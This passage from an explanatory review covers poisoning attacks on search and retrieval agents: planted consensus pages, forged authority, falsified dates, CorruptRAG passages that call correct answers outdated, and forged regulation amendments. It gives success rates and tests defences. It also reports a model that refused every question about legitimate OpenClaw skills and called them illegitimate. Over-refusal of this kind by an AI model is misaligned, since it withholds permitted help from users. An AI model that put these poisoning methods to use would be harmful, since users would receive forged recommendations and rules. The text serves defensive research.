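Chen and colleagues tested a defence prompt on three models, basing it on guidance from OWASP, a software security organization. The prompt ranks kinds of evidence by reliability, instructs the agent to find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and warns that web pages may be hostile. In a separate test, they ran the same models inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that supplies its own standing instructions, tools and add-ons.

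| Model | No defence | Defence prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The defence prompt lowered the overall attack success rate on all three models. On Gemini, it reduced the success of synthetic consensus from 73% to 55% but did not reduce that of the citation chain (66% without the prompt and 68% with it). Requiring two or three sources may not help much when an attacker supplies three.

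OpenClaw had opposite effects on different models. The attack success rate for forged authority rose by 31.8 percentage points on Gemini, from 12 of the 44 questions to 26, but fell by 11.4 points on DeepSeek and 9.1 points on MiniMax. The researchers did not identify which part of OpenClaw was responsible. An operator therefore cannot assume a model tested on its own will behave the same way inside an agent product.

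The test also needed a few changes to OpenClaw, including an explicit instruction to search. Without that instruction, Gemini searched in 29% of cases and MiniMax in 0.3%. In ordinary use, the assistant might often answer without searching and so never retrieve the planted pages.

### Rejecting legitimate products

An agent could get a perfect score on SearchGEO by never recommending anything unfamiliar, because the products promoted in the attacks were all invented. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test for false rejection, where an agent tells the user that a legitimate product is fake or unsafe. The test covered agent skills, add-ons that equip an AI agent for a task such as booking travel or running payroll. Mistakenly endorsing a skill could lead a user to install an attacker's software.

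With genuine search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of ten questions about OpenClaw skills, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or its skills were legitimate. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten properly. When three planted pages promoted an invented skill, Claude again refused every time, but GPT-5.4-mini recommended the skill and supplied the installation command in all ten cases. In another 18 cases across three families of agent software, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 invented skills, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Claude accepted none.

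GPT-5.4-mini's 0.8% in the main test was therefore a poor guide to how it would handle a new kind of product. If it had resisted mainly by relying on its training, that training probably helped little here. Claude's false rejections seem to depend on what is at stake. They disappeared when the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the agent only read information, for example by summarizing flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude also made no false rejections on three questions about another agent product, Hermes Agent, or on eight about ordinary developer tools. These samples are too small to show how common the problem is.

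Luo and Chen found a similar drawback in automatic filters. One filter deleted any recommended brand that the model would not have named without searching. It removed the invented brand in 95% of cases, along with 62–79% of the legitimate recommendations. Such a filter also defeats the purpose of searching, which is to find things the model does not already know. In the shop example, the equivalent mistake would be for the chatbot to distrust the genuine 30-day policy and tell the customer it cannot confirm any refund period.

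### What the percentages depend on

SearchGEO guarantees that the agent's first search returns the planted pages, so its attack success rate (ASR) measures success only after an attacker has got them into the results. If an attacker managed that for one question in ten, a 73% ASR would mean success on about 7% of questions. The test doesn't estimate how often attackers manage it, but there is evidence that they can. *GEOHunter* (2026) reports that a real operation's promotional articles reached the references and text of AI answers. For at least 52% of queries in Luo and Chen's Chinese search results, the top page was on a site where users write the content.

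The forged institutions in SearchGEO were all fictional because the researchers ruled out impersonating real ones. The 14.2% result for forged authority therefore does not show what would happen if a page claimed to come from a well-known hospital or regulator. A famous name might make the page more persuasive or the claim easier to check.

The test's stored search results also omit some features of the live web that can protect or endanger users. Rankings stayed fixed, and agents got no live signals of a page's freshness. About 30% of the stored results contained only a snippet because the full page was paywalled or blocked automated access, so agents had less genuine text to compare with the planted pages.

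GPT-5.4-mini wrote the first version of the planted pages, scored all the answers and was one of the 13 models tested. The researchers checked for bias in two ways, both using GPT-5.4-mini's answers. In the first check, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a sample of the planted pages, and at most one result changed. GPT-5.4-mini is therefore unlikely to have resisted the attacks merely by recognizing its own writing, but the check doesn't show how Gemini would have responded to the rewritten pages. In the second, Claude Opus 4.7 scored a sample of cases and agreed with GPT-5.4-mini on all of them. However, only two attacks on GPT-5.4-mini had succeeded in the main test, so the sample contained very few endorsements to disagree about.

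### Other tests and newer models

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested 17 models on 300 cases covering misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful advice and hidden instructions. Each test added one unreliable page after the genuine search results. Attack success rates ranged from 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini. The rates are high partly because the researchers kept only cases in which the attack had already worked on a small model, Qwen3-8B. As in SearchGEO, false information was generally more effective than hidden instructions.

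In SafeSearch, GPT-4.1-mini's attack success rate (ASR) was 90.5% when it received one set of search results and 57.4% when it could plan several rounds of searches. Reminding it that websites may be unreliable did little. Using GPT-4.1-mini as a separate detector roughly halved ASR, although it caught only 44% of the unreliable pages. The model could therefore recognize some bad pages when that was its only task, yet it often relied on such pages when answering questions.

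Luo and Chen's results nearly reverse SearchGEO's ranking of two models. Gemini 3 Flash was the least vulnerable of their 12 models, recommending the invented brand in 13.3% of cases, compared with 49.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The difference may arise because they changed only the brand name in a genuine page, which left no coordinated campaign for Claude to detect. Their models also could not run further searches. When they replaced the whole text with an invented review, the rate rose for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a low ASR on one kind of forgery does not guarantee a low ASR on another.

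Warnings did not reliably help either. When Luo and Chen told the models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to look for agreement between sources, the rate rose by an average of 24 points in the six commercial models. They think the instruction made models pay attention to a name they would otherwise have ignored. Another possible reason is that the invented brand was in all three top pages, so the sources seemed to agree. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied flawed products whose sellers rewrite their own pages. The rewriting raised the rate at which agents recommended these products by up to 83.2 points, and simple defences lowered it by at most 39.2 points.

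Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They kept the false claim and the number of planted pages the same but presented the claim with three levels of apparent support: a plain assertion, an ordinary guide or review, and a set of ratings, certificates and reports. They counted only cases in which the invented brand appeared in what the agent retrieved. Most of the ten models recommended the brand more often when the claim appeared to be corroborated. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended it in 30% of cases with the plain assertion and 52% with the ratings, certificates and reports. For GPT-5.6 Sol the figures were 33% and 47%, while Kimi K3 stayed between 32% and 38% at all three levels.

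A defence prompt reduced Claude's rate with the apparent evidence to 33% but left GPT-5.6 Sol's at 43%. Across all ten models, agents looked for and read independent evidence about the brand in about 2% of cases without the prompt and 17% with it. That share was the same at all three levels, yet the agents endorsed the brand in 29% of cases with the plain assertion and 39% with the apparent evidence. Bi and colleagues could identify only 23 cases under this prompt in which an agent accepted the false claim and then found independent evidence, too few to establish how often checking corrects the mistake.

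## False dates and false claims of being newer

A recent document often deserves more trust than an old one, because rules, prices and telephone numbers change. A forger can exploit this by putting a false date on a document, by claiming in it that earlier documents are out of date, or by presenting it as an official amendment to a genuine rule. All three are temporal spoofing, and a forged amendment is also fake authority.

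### Scoring documents by date

For the refund question, a system that ranks only by similarity puts the shop's withdrawn policy (0.84) ahead of the current one (0.82). Many systems avoid such mistakes by adding points for recency. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses this formula:

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × 2^(−age / h)

The weight α sets how much similarity counts compared with recency. The half-life h is the number of days it takes for the recency points to fall by half. If the shop sets α to 0.7 and h to 180 days, its current policy, issued 90 days ago, scores:

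0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 2^(−90/180) = 0.574 + 0.212 = 0.786

| Document | Similarity | Stated age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.82 | 90 days | 0.786 |
| Withdrawn policy, true date | 0.84 | 720 days | 0.607 |
| Withdrawn policy, redated to today | 0.84 | 0 days | 0.888 |
| Forged notice, dated today | 0.88 | 0 days | 0.916 |

With true dates, the current policy is well ahead of the withdrawn one, but changing the withdrawn policy's date to any day in the past 107 days puts it back in front. The forged notice could claim to be 147 days old and still win. The shop can't solve this by dropping the recency points, because the withdrawn policy would then win without any tampering.

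The half-life also has to suit the documents. Grofsky's default, meant for security logs, is 14 days. At that setting, both refund policies are so old that they get almost no recency points, and the withdrawn one scores higher, 0.588 to 0.577, although both dates are true. According to *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026), the personal assistant OpenClaw uses a half-life of 30 days. In the shop's formula, a 30-day half-life would put the current policy only slightly ahead, 0.612 to 0.588.

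Grofsky tested the formula on 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities, with five requests for the newest flaws of a given type. Ranking by similarity alone never put the newest relevant description in the top ten. The formula did so for two requests with α at 0.7 and for three with α at 0.3. At 0.3, however, 68% of the top ten results were relevant, compared with 84% for similarity alone. For four of the five requests, the newest description was not among the 50 most similar, so a system that adds recency points only to such a shortlist would miss it. Five requests are too few for a reliable failure rate, but recency scoring can clearly fail even when nobody has falsified a date.

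A method in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) multiplies a document's relevance by a weight that falls with age, and gives undated documents the average weight of the dated ones. This is reasonable when dates are missing by accident, but an attacker could exploit it by deleting an old date. A document 720 days old gets a weight of about 0.07, and removing its date would usually raise that considerably.

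A system could also ignore the stated date and sort documents by when it received them, as one method in *When Old Facts Return* (2026) does. A false date written in a document wouldn't change its place in that order. But the paper notes that such sorting can put recent text ahead of relevant text. Anyone who uploaded the withdrawn policy again would also make it the newest document in the corpus. A timestamp signed by a trusted service would be harder to fake than a date in the document.

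### How added dates affect rerankers

A language model used as a reranker may respond to dates even if no formula includes them. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added artificial publication dates to passages and left the rest of the text unchanged. They used 53 questions from the 2021 edition and 76 from the 2022 edition of a standard search test by TREC, a US evaluation programme.

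For each question, BM25 retrieved 100 passages and a model ranked them by relevance. The researchers then put a date in front of each passage, going up one year at a time from 1926 for the first-ranked passage to 2025 for the last. The model ranked the dated passages again. If it had ranked them only by date, newest first, it would have reversed the list.

The ranges in the table cover the two sets of questions. The last column comes from a separate experiment with pairs of passages.

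| Model | Average change in rank, in places | Top ten became newer by, in years | Choices reversed in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8–2.0 | 1.3–1.4 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 2.1–2.3 | 1.3–1.9 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.6–3.8 | 3.0–3.2 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.9–2.3 | 0.8–1.5 | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.5–3.7 | 2.0–2.8 | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.4–2.6 | 2.2–2.8 | 21.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0–5.3 | 3.9–4.8 | 25.2% |

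GPT-3.5-turbo moved one passage 95 places, but the average effect was much smaller. The largest shift, in Llama 3 8B's ranking, made the top ten 4.8 years newer on average, while reversing the list would have made it 90 years newer. One year corresponds to one place, so the passages in Llama 3 8B's new top ten had an average rank of about 10.3 in the first list. The average would have been 5.5 if the same ten passages had stayed in the top ten.

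Fang and colleagues conclude that every model favours newer passages, but the ranking experiment doesn't establish this. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so any replacement, even a random one, would make the group newer. For the same reason, the bottom ten could only become older. The researchers didn't have the models rank the list a second time without dates, so they couldn't tell how much of the movement was ordinary instability.

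The experiment with pairs is better evidence. Four open-weight models chose the more relevant of two passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again with the passages in the same order. On average across the questions, the models switched to the passage dated 2025 in 9–25% of pairs. The effect of the dates themselves may be smaller, because almost any added text could change some of these close choices and no test gave both passages the same date.

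A false date would be most useful to a forger when the choice between passages is close. The shop's current and withdrawn policies are about equally relevant to the customer's question, so a reranker has little besides the date to separate them. If the dates are true, a preference for newer passages would help it choose correctly. A test of reranking on 317 real reversals, with both accurate and wrong dates, bears more directly on the trade-off between that benefit and the risk from false dates.

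In both model families, the larger model was more resistant overall. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and they were prompted to judge which passage was relevant, not which was still valid, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would choose between two versions of a policy.

### Calling the correct answer outdated

A false date has no effect on a system that neither scores dates nor shows them to the model. A passage that claims in its text to be newer can still mislead the model, which reads that claim with the rest of the passage. CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, plants one such passage per question. The passage begins by repeating the question, so the retriever scores the two as highly similar. It then mentions the correct answer, calls it outdated, and claims that the latest data support the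 attacker's answer. In a second version, a language model rewrites the claim as ordinary prose so that it can also affect answers to related questions.

The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system first. Mentioning that answer helps the attack because it gives the system a reason to discount the genuine documents. If the forged refund notice stated only a 90-day limit, it would contradict the current policy. If it also described 30 days as the old limit, the current policy would look outdated.

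The researchers used 100 questions from each of three datasets and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. The retriever fetched five passages per question, and each attack could plant only one. The table gives the attack success rate as a percentage, averaged over the four models.

| Planted passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 58.3 | 71.8 | 60.5 |
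| Instruction to give the false answer | 76.5 | 88.5 | 75.0 |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 92.5 | 92.8 | 89.5 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 91.8 | 93.5 | 90.5 |

CorruptRAG clearly beats the other attacks, but the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from claiming to be newer. Its passage also names the correct answer and rejects it, which could persuade a model without any mention of time. The researchers deleted the words "outdated", "incorrect", "latest" and "correct" one at a time, and the success rate never fell by more than six percentage points. They interpret this as robustness. It also means that no single word was essential, but each shortened passage still contained most of the original claim. A passage that rejected the correct answer without referring to time would have been a better comparison.

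Some of the test questions concern facts that can't change, such as who hosted and won the first World Cup in 1930. GPT-4o-mini answered Brazil after reading a claim that the latest data contradicted the older answer, Uruguay. Refund periods do change, so a claim that the limit is now 90 days would be more believable.

The researchers also tested several defences. This table gives the success rates in per cent for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions:

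| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, fixed wording | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 97 | 95 |
| Rewording the user's question | 65 | 91 | 90 |
| Removing passages that contain instructions | Not tested | 94 | 92 |
| Adding five correct passages to the corpus | 14 | 80 | 81 |

Rewording the question worked better on MS-MARCO, where it reduced the success rate of the fixed version from 92% to 74%, partly because the retriever fetched the planted passage less often. A model used to detect instructions removed nearly all the passages that contained instructions to give a false answer, but it found at most 10% of CorruptRAG's passages on any dataset because they consist of statements. False statements also had more effect than hidden instructions in SearchGEO.

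Adding correct passages almost stopped PoisonedRAG but had much less effect on CorruptRAG, even though the system retrieved ten passages instead of five. This differs from the Heidelberg experiment, where a second copy of a claim was usually enough to make the model favor it. Correct passages may have less effect on CorruptRAG because its planted passage describes the correct answer as a widespread old error, so further passages containing that answer seem to fit the description. An operator can't rely on outnumbering such a passage with genuine ones.

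These success rates may not hold for newer models, since the effect of single-document attacks varies widely from one model to another.

### Forged amendments to building regulations

In some fields, new documents routinely replace parts of older ones. Governments amend building rules, for example, by publishing documents that change a few values and leave the rest in force. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested whether an assistant for such rules would accept a forged amendment.

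The assistant's main corpus consisted of two official volumes: the UK government's Approved Documents, which give guidance on meeting the building regulations, and the accompanying manual. The assistant ran on LightRAG, an open-source system that divides a corpus into chunks and also builds a graph of the things the documents mention, such as a staircase or a fire exit, and the relations between them. A language model builds this graph during indexing and writes a short description of each thing and relation. When a question arrives, the system puts both chunks and descriptions into the prompt. The two volumes produced 850 chunks, 12,113 things and 22,751 relations.

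He wrote 150 questions, most of which asked for a number, and ran each one three times. The answering model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An attacker could add documents to the corpus but couldn't change the ones already there. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the false value and left out the correct one.

An attack modelled on PoisonedRAG, with five planted passages per question, succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%). Another attack, which targeted the graph by inventing competing relations, succeeded on 22 (15%). Both rates are far below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported, though the stricter definition of success makes them hard to compare.

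The thesis tested forged amendments separately, in three cases. Each used a notice, supposedly from 2026, that changed one value:

| Provision | Genuine value | False value | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced travel distance in a small block of flats | 4.5 m | 3.5 m | Stricter |
| Width of certain escape stairs | 800 mm | 900 mm | Stricter |
| Height of guarding at roof edges | 1,100 mm | 1,000 mm | Looser |

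He ran each case three times on the main corpus and three times on a larger 70-document corpus, which included genuine amendment booklets. All 18 answers repeated the false value and stated that a 2026 amendment had replaced the genuine value.

However, the forged amendments had a success rate of zero under the definition used for the other attacks. The answers still contained the correct value but described it as superseded. One answer gave the stair width as 800 mm in the 2019 text and then said the amendment had raised it to 900 mm. The automatic scoring marked 10 of the 18 answers correct and the other 8 partly correct, although an architect who followed any of them would have used the forged value.

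The different ways of counting also make it impossible to tell whether an amendment is more effective than a plain false value. The thesis does not measure how often the assistant presents plain false values as current when they are planted for the same three provisions. It does cite one piece of evidence from an attack called GRAGPoison, which adds a cover story to false relations in a graph. In separate tests of the story's parts, the claim that the false relation was more recent had the most influence.

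The assistant sometimes confused versions of a rule even without an attacker. Five questions were about rules that would change 18 days later. With each of the two larger corpora, one of the five answers described a rule as current when it wasn't yet in force. When asked directly whether a rule was in force, the assistant answered correctly.

Across the 150 questions, PoisonedRAG-style passages and the graph attack both reduced accuracy without making the assistant sound much less certain, so the wording of its answers gave users little warning. On one corpus with planted passages, the model gave 75% of its answers the top confidence rating, but only 62% of those were correct. With no planted passages, 91% of its top-rated answers were correct.

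### A list of approved documents

He also tested three defences, separately and together. The first was a list of approved files, each with a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. A new forged notice or an altered copy of an approved document would not match the list. The ranking formula gave chunks from unapproved documents such low scores that they didn't reach the prompt.

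The second defence compared the graph's relations with a table of 145 known values. The third had another model check each sentence of the answer against the evidence it cited, and withheld the answer if that model couldn't confirm every sentence. The test used the graph attack on 72 questions, with three runs each. All figures are percentages, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Refused | Correct |
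|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| Approved list | 2.3 | 0.0 | 85.6 |
| Table of values | 16.7 | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| Evidence check | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 |
| All three | 0.0 | 79.6 | 16.7 |

The three defences together reduced the attack success rate to zero, but mostly because the evidence check left users without an answer. Used alone, that check also cut accuracy from 90% to 15% on 78 questions that nobody had attacked. The approved list worked much better because it kept planted chunks out of the prompt instead of trying to judge whether they were true.

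The list did not measurably hurt performance on unattacked questions in this setup, but that result depends on the rest of the ranking formula. Another part of the formula penalizes chunks that only one of the system's search methods finds. When He changed one of those methods, accuracy on a corpus with no planted documents fell by 32 percentage points.

The list also left a gap. It blocked chunks from unapproved documents, but the language model had already used those documents to write descriptions for the graph, and the descriptions carried no record of their sources. In the few attacks that still succeeded, the answer cited no planted chunk. He examined this route with a genuine 2026 amendment and 20 questions that depended on it:

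| Genuine amendment | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Not in the corpus | 3 of 20 |
| In the corpus but not on the approved list | 17 of 20 |
| In the corpus and on the approved list | 16 of 20 |

The list should have blocked the amendment in the second case, but it made no difference. He could look for the amendment's distinctive wording in the prompts for 16 of the questions. The wording appeared in the graph's descriptions for 14 of them and never in the chunks. A forged amendment could reach the model in the same way.

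The thesis therefore recommends applying the list before indexing, so that no unapproved document contributes to the graph. This follows from the results, but the thesis tests the list only at retrieval and only against the graph attack. Applying it earlier would probably stop the forged amendments too, since the assistant would never process them.

It would also have a drawback that the experiment did not reveal. If the operator forgot to approve a genuine amendment, the assistant could not access it and would probably score close to 3 instead of 17 on those 20 questions. Somebody would have to check and approve new amendments quickly, and remove lapsed documents such as the shop's withdrawn policy, which would otherwise still match the list.

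He stated the main hypotheses before running any attack, which makes the comparisons between attacks and defences more credible. But one person wrote the questions and analysed the results, and the thesis covers one version of LightRAG, one answering model and one country's rules. The 18 answers about forged amendments come from only three notices, so they don't support a general success rate. Even if such notices fooled the assistant only 37% of the time, all three would succeed in about one experiment in twenty. The gap in the list depends on LightRAG's graph, and a system that retrieves only chunks might get enough protection from filtering chunks at retrieval.

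## Genuine documents that no longer apply: the test of 317 reversals

A superseded document, such as the shop's withdrawn refund policy, can mislead a chatbot even when it is dated correctly. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested how often such documents make a language model abandon a correct answer. They call this poisoning, although it doesn't require an attacker.

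### Questions whose answers have changed

The researchers collected 317 reversals, cases in which a change in official guidance or rules made a correct answer wrong. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. One medical example is the once-standard advice to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack to patients whose hearts still pump well. A legal example is the *Chevron* decision, under which US courts deferred to federal agencies for four decades until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024.

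Each reversal comes with a question, the current answer, the old answer, and a short document supporting each answer. The content of both documents comes from dated official sources, but the models saw only a single line with a year and the recommended action, not the original guidelines or judgments. Style and length therefore can't favour either version, but the format also removes clues to a document's age, such as a mention of a repealed law.

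A model may get a question wrong without reading anything, and the old document should not take the blame for that. Ahmed and colleagues therefore counted only answers that the model had right on its own:

overturned rate = W / C

C is the number of questions the model answers correctly without a document. W is the number of those that it no longer answers correctly after reading the old document. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right on its own, and 24 of those 60 wrong with the old document, the rate is W/C = 24/60, or 40%. The other 40 questions don't count.

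This rate counts unclear answers as well as the specific wrong one, unlike an attack success rate. But in one part of the test, 33 of the 36 correct answers that Qwen 2.5 7B lost were replaced by the old recommendation. GPT-4o classified the answers. It agreed with human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 200, but on only 84% of the sampled answers about platform policy.

### The effect of one old document

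The most detailed test used medical questions and two small models. The researchers gave the document either a neutral heading or one that described it as the most current. They also varied whether the prompt told the model to follow the document when it conflicted with prior knowledge. The table gives the share of correct answers that the old document overturned.

| Heading and instruction | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
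|---|---|---|
| Neutral heading, no instruction | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" heading, no instruction | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral heading, instruction to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" heading, instruction to follow the document | 76% | 66% |

An old document did considerable harm even without an instruction to trust it. Adding that instruction, which operators often have good reason to do, roughly doubled the harm.

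Ahmed and colleagues write that the "most current" heading does not cause the effect. That is true when the instruction is present, but without it the heading raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61%. An old document with that heading also involves temporal spoofing, because the heading is false. This matters for the comparison between fields, which used both the heading and the instruction:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
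|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Each figure rests on only 37 to 75 questions, so small differences mean little. The larger models were no safer overall, and they did worse in medicine. The instruction and the heading often had less effect outside medicine. For example, Llama 3.1 8B lost 17% of its correct legal answers with a neutral heading and no instruction, and 20% with both the instruction and the heading.

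GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, answered 92–100% of the questions correctly on its own, depending on the field. In medicine, one old document per question still overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers, or 89%. The rates in other fields were much lower, at 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The paper does not specify the instruction used in this test, but it was probably the one to follow the document, which the paper describes as standard across its behavioural tests.

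The paper doesn't explain why the results for medicine are so much worse. One possible reason is that these medical changes are recent, so the training data may contain far more text supporting the old advice. In another test, all twelve models did worse on the 87 medical reversals than on 33 much older ones. GPT-4o, for instance, got 76% of the recent ones right and all of the older ones.

When six models were instructed to follow the document, current documents corrected 97–100% of the medical answers the models had got wrong on their own, and none of the correct answers became wrong. An operator can't solve the problem of outdated documents by telling a model to rely on its training, because the model would lose these corrections.

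Asking the model whether a document is out of date doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate prompt, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 old medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When answering the questions, it still abandoned 35 of 53 correct answers after reading documents it had labelled superseded. Pradhan and Goley found a similar gap in a model that could recognize impossible statistics when reviewing a claim but often accepted them when weighing several sources.

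### The same document on two dates

The old and current documents contain different recommendations, so a model's reaction could depend on the recommendation itself rather than on whether it still applies. Ahmed and colleagues controlled for this in an experiment on 50 reversals for which official sources clearly show when the old advice lapsed. They gave each model the same old document twice and changed only the evaluation date, the date for which the model had to answer. The advice was in force on one date but not on the other. Each time, the model chose between the old answer and the current one.

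The researchers call their measure the applicability gap:

gap = share of old answers while the advice is in force − share of old answers after it lapses

Suppose a model chooses the old answer for 46 of the 50 questions at the earlier date and for 40 at the later date. Its gap is 92% − 80%, or 12 percentage points. A perfect model would score 100. A model that always follows the document or always ignores it scores zero.

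Some prompts gave only the dates, while others also stated when the old advice stopped applying, in a sentence or in a small table. These are the gaps in percentage points, without an instruction to follow the document:

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
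| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Llama 3.1 70B switched correctly on 7 of the 50 questions with dates only, and on 47 or 50 with the end date, depending on the format. The smaller models improved much less, and their gaps with dates only may be due to chance.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that capable models can apply a rule about validity but do not reliably infer it from ordinary dates. The second half seems a little harsh, because the dates-only prompt gave no indication of when the advice had lapsed. A model could succeed only if it remembered the change from training, and a person who had never heard of the change would do no better. Once the prompt includes the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for storing that date with a document, at least for large models. For a small model, the software should compare the dates instead.

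The researchers also tested how the two large models used the evaluation date. For each model, they took up to 20 questions on which it already switched correctly. They then copied the model's internal numbers for the evaluation date from the prompt where the advice was in force into the prompt where it had lapsed. The preference for the old answer came back almost completely. Copying the numbers for the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect.

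That return is less surprising than it may sound, since copying the numbers at the model's first layer is much like retyping the date. Following the change through the later layers is more informative. The date first influenced the final decision mainly through attention, the mechanism by which a model passes information from one part of a text to another. Some of the same components also helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number was above a threshold. The large models thus seem to use a general ability to compare when they judge whether a document has expired, and that ability is of little use without an end date.

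### A reranker that favours recent documents

A reranker might keep the old document out of the prompt altogether. Ahmed and colleagues built a corpus with one current and two outdated documents for each question, and scored them like this:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text has explicit wording about replacement

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the corpus to 1 for the newest. The table compares the share of answers counted as poisoned under ordinary similarity search and under the reranker.

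| Questions and model | Accurate dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% → 54% | 67% → 66% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% → 61% | 75% → 71% |
| Medicine, Qwen 2.5 7B | 61% → 56% | 60% → 57% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62% → 53% | 49% → 51% |

With accurate dates, the reranker lowered the rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. The published fractions are consistent with rates calculated over all 100 legal and 87 medical questions, including those the models got wrong unaided. If so, these rates are not comparable with the overturned rates in the earlier tests, but the comparison between the two search methods is still valid.

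More than half the answers remained wrong even with accurate dates, perhaps partly because of the scoring formula. In a corpus that spans 40 years, a document four years newer than a competing one gains only 0.05 points, which a small difference in wording can cancel. Under ideal test conditions, a simpler recency rule cut the number of overturned answers from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to none for Claude.

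With wrong dates, the reranker never chose the current document in any of the four fields, so it did worse than similarity search alone. The paper gives no figures for how this would affect the system's answers. A system with such a reranker depends on its documents' dates, and someone who falsifies them can exploit that.

### Old and current passages in one prompt

A search often returns both the outdated and the current version of a fact. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, studied this by comparing monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. They extracted sentences whose facts had changed, then used a language model to write 96,124 questions about them. Their tests used a sample of 10,000 questions.

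A correct answer scored 1, an admission of uncertainty 0, and a wrong answer −1. The prompts included today's date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prioritize the most current information. In the comparison below, every prompt had three passages. One contained the current answer. The other two were either two irrelevant passages on a similar subject, or one such passage and one outdated passage.

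| Model | Score, no outdated passage | Score, one outdated passage | Wrong answers, none outdated | Wrong answers, one outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7% | 67.0% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5% | 48.2% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.1% | 34.6% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

For these questions, "prefer the newest" was the right rule, and the models had the rule and the dates to follow it. But replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one lowered their scores by 22 to 39 points. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may follow the rule better.

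The order of the same three passages also mattered. Putting the newest first helped Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 79.5% that way and 54.0% with the oldest first, but it badly hurt Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored 6.7% and 52.2%. With more irrelevant passages added and the newest still first, Qwen's score fell to −2.8%, below the zero it would have scored by declining every question. That comparison is easier to interpret than the one Ouyang and colleagues make, which is that the score is worse than random guessing.

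Ouyang and colleagues also tested a search engine that lowered the scores of older documents. This reduced the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current document also fell, from 87% to 70%. Lowering those scores may have promoted newer documents that had nothing to do with the question.

### When the older law governs

All the questions in HoH are about the present, but lawyers often need the law as it stood on an earlier date, because courts generally judge an event by the rules in force when it happened. France's standard corporate tax rate, for example, fell in steps from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022. A system that always uses the newest text will give the wrong rate for a company's 2018 taxes.

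Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, built a test called FiscalQA Pro from 32,436 versions of articles in French tax codes. It has 209 questions about values that applied on particular dates. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered under three conditions:

| What the model received | Correct article and value |
|---|---|
| No documents | 3.0% |
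| The current version of the right article | 2.7% |
| Articles in the version in force on the date in question | 98.3% |

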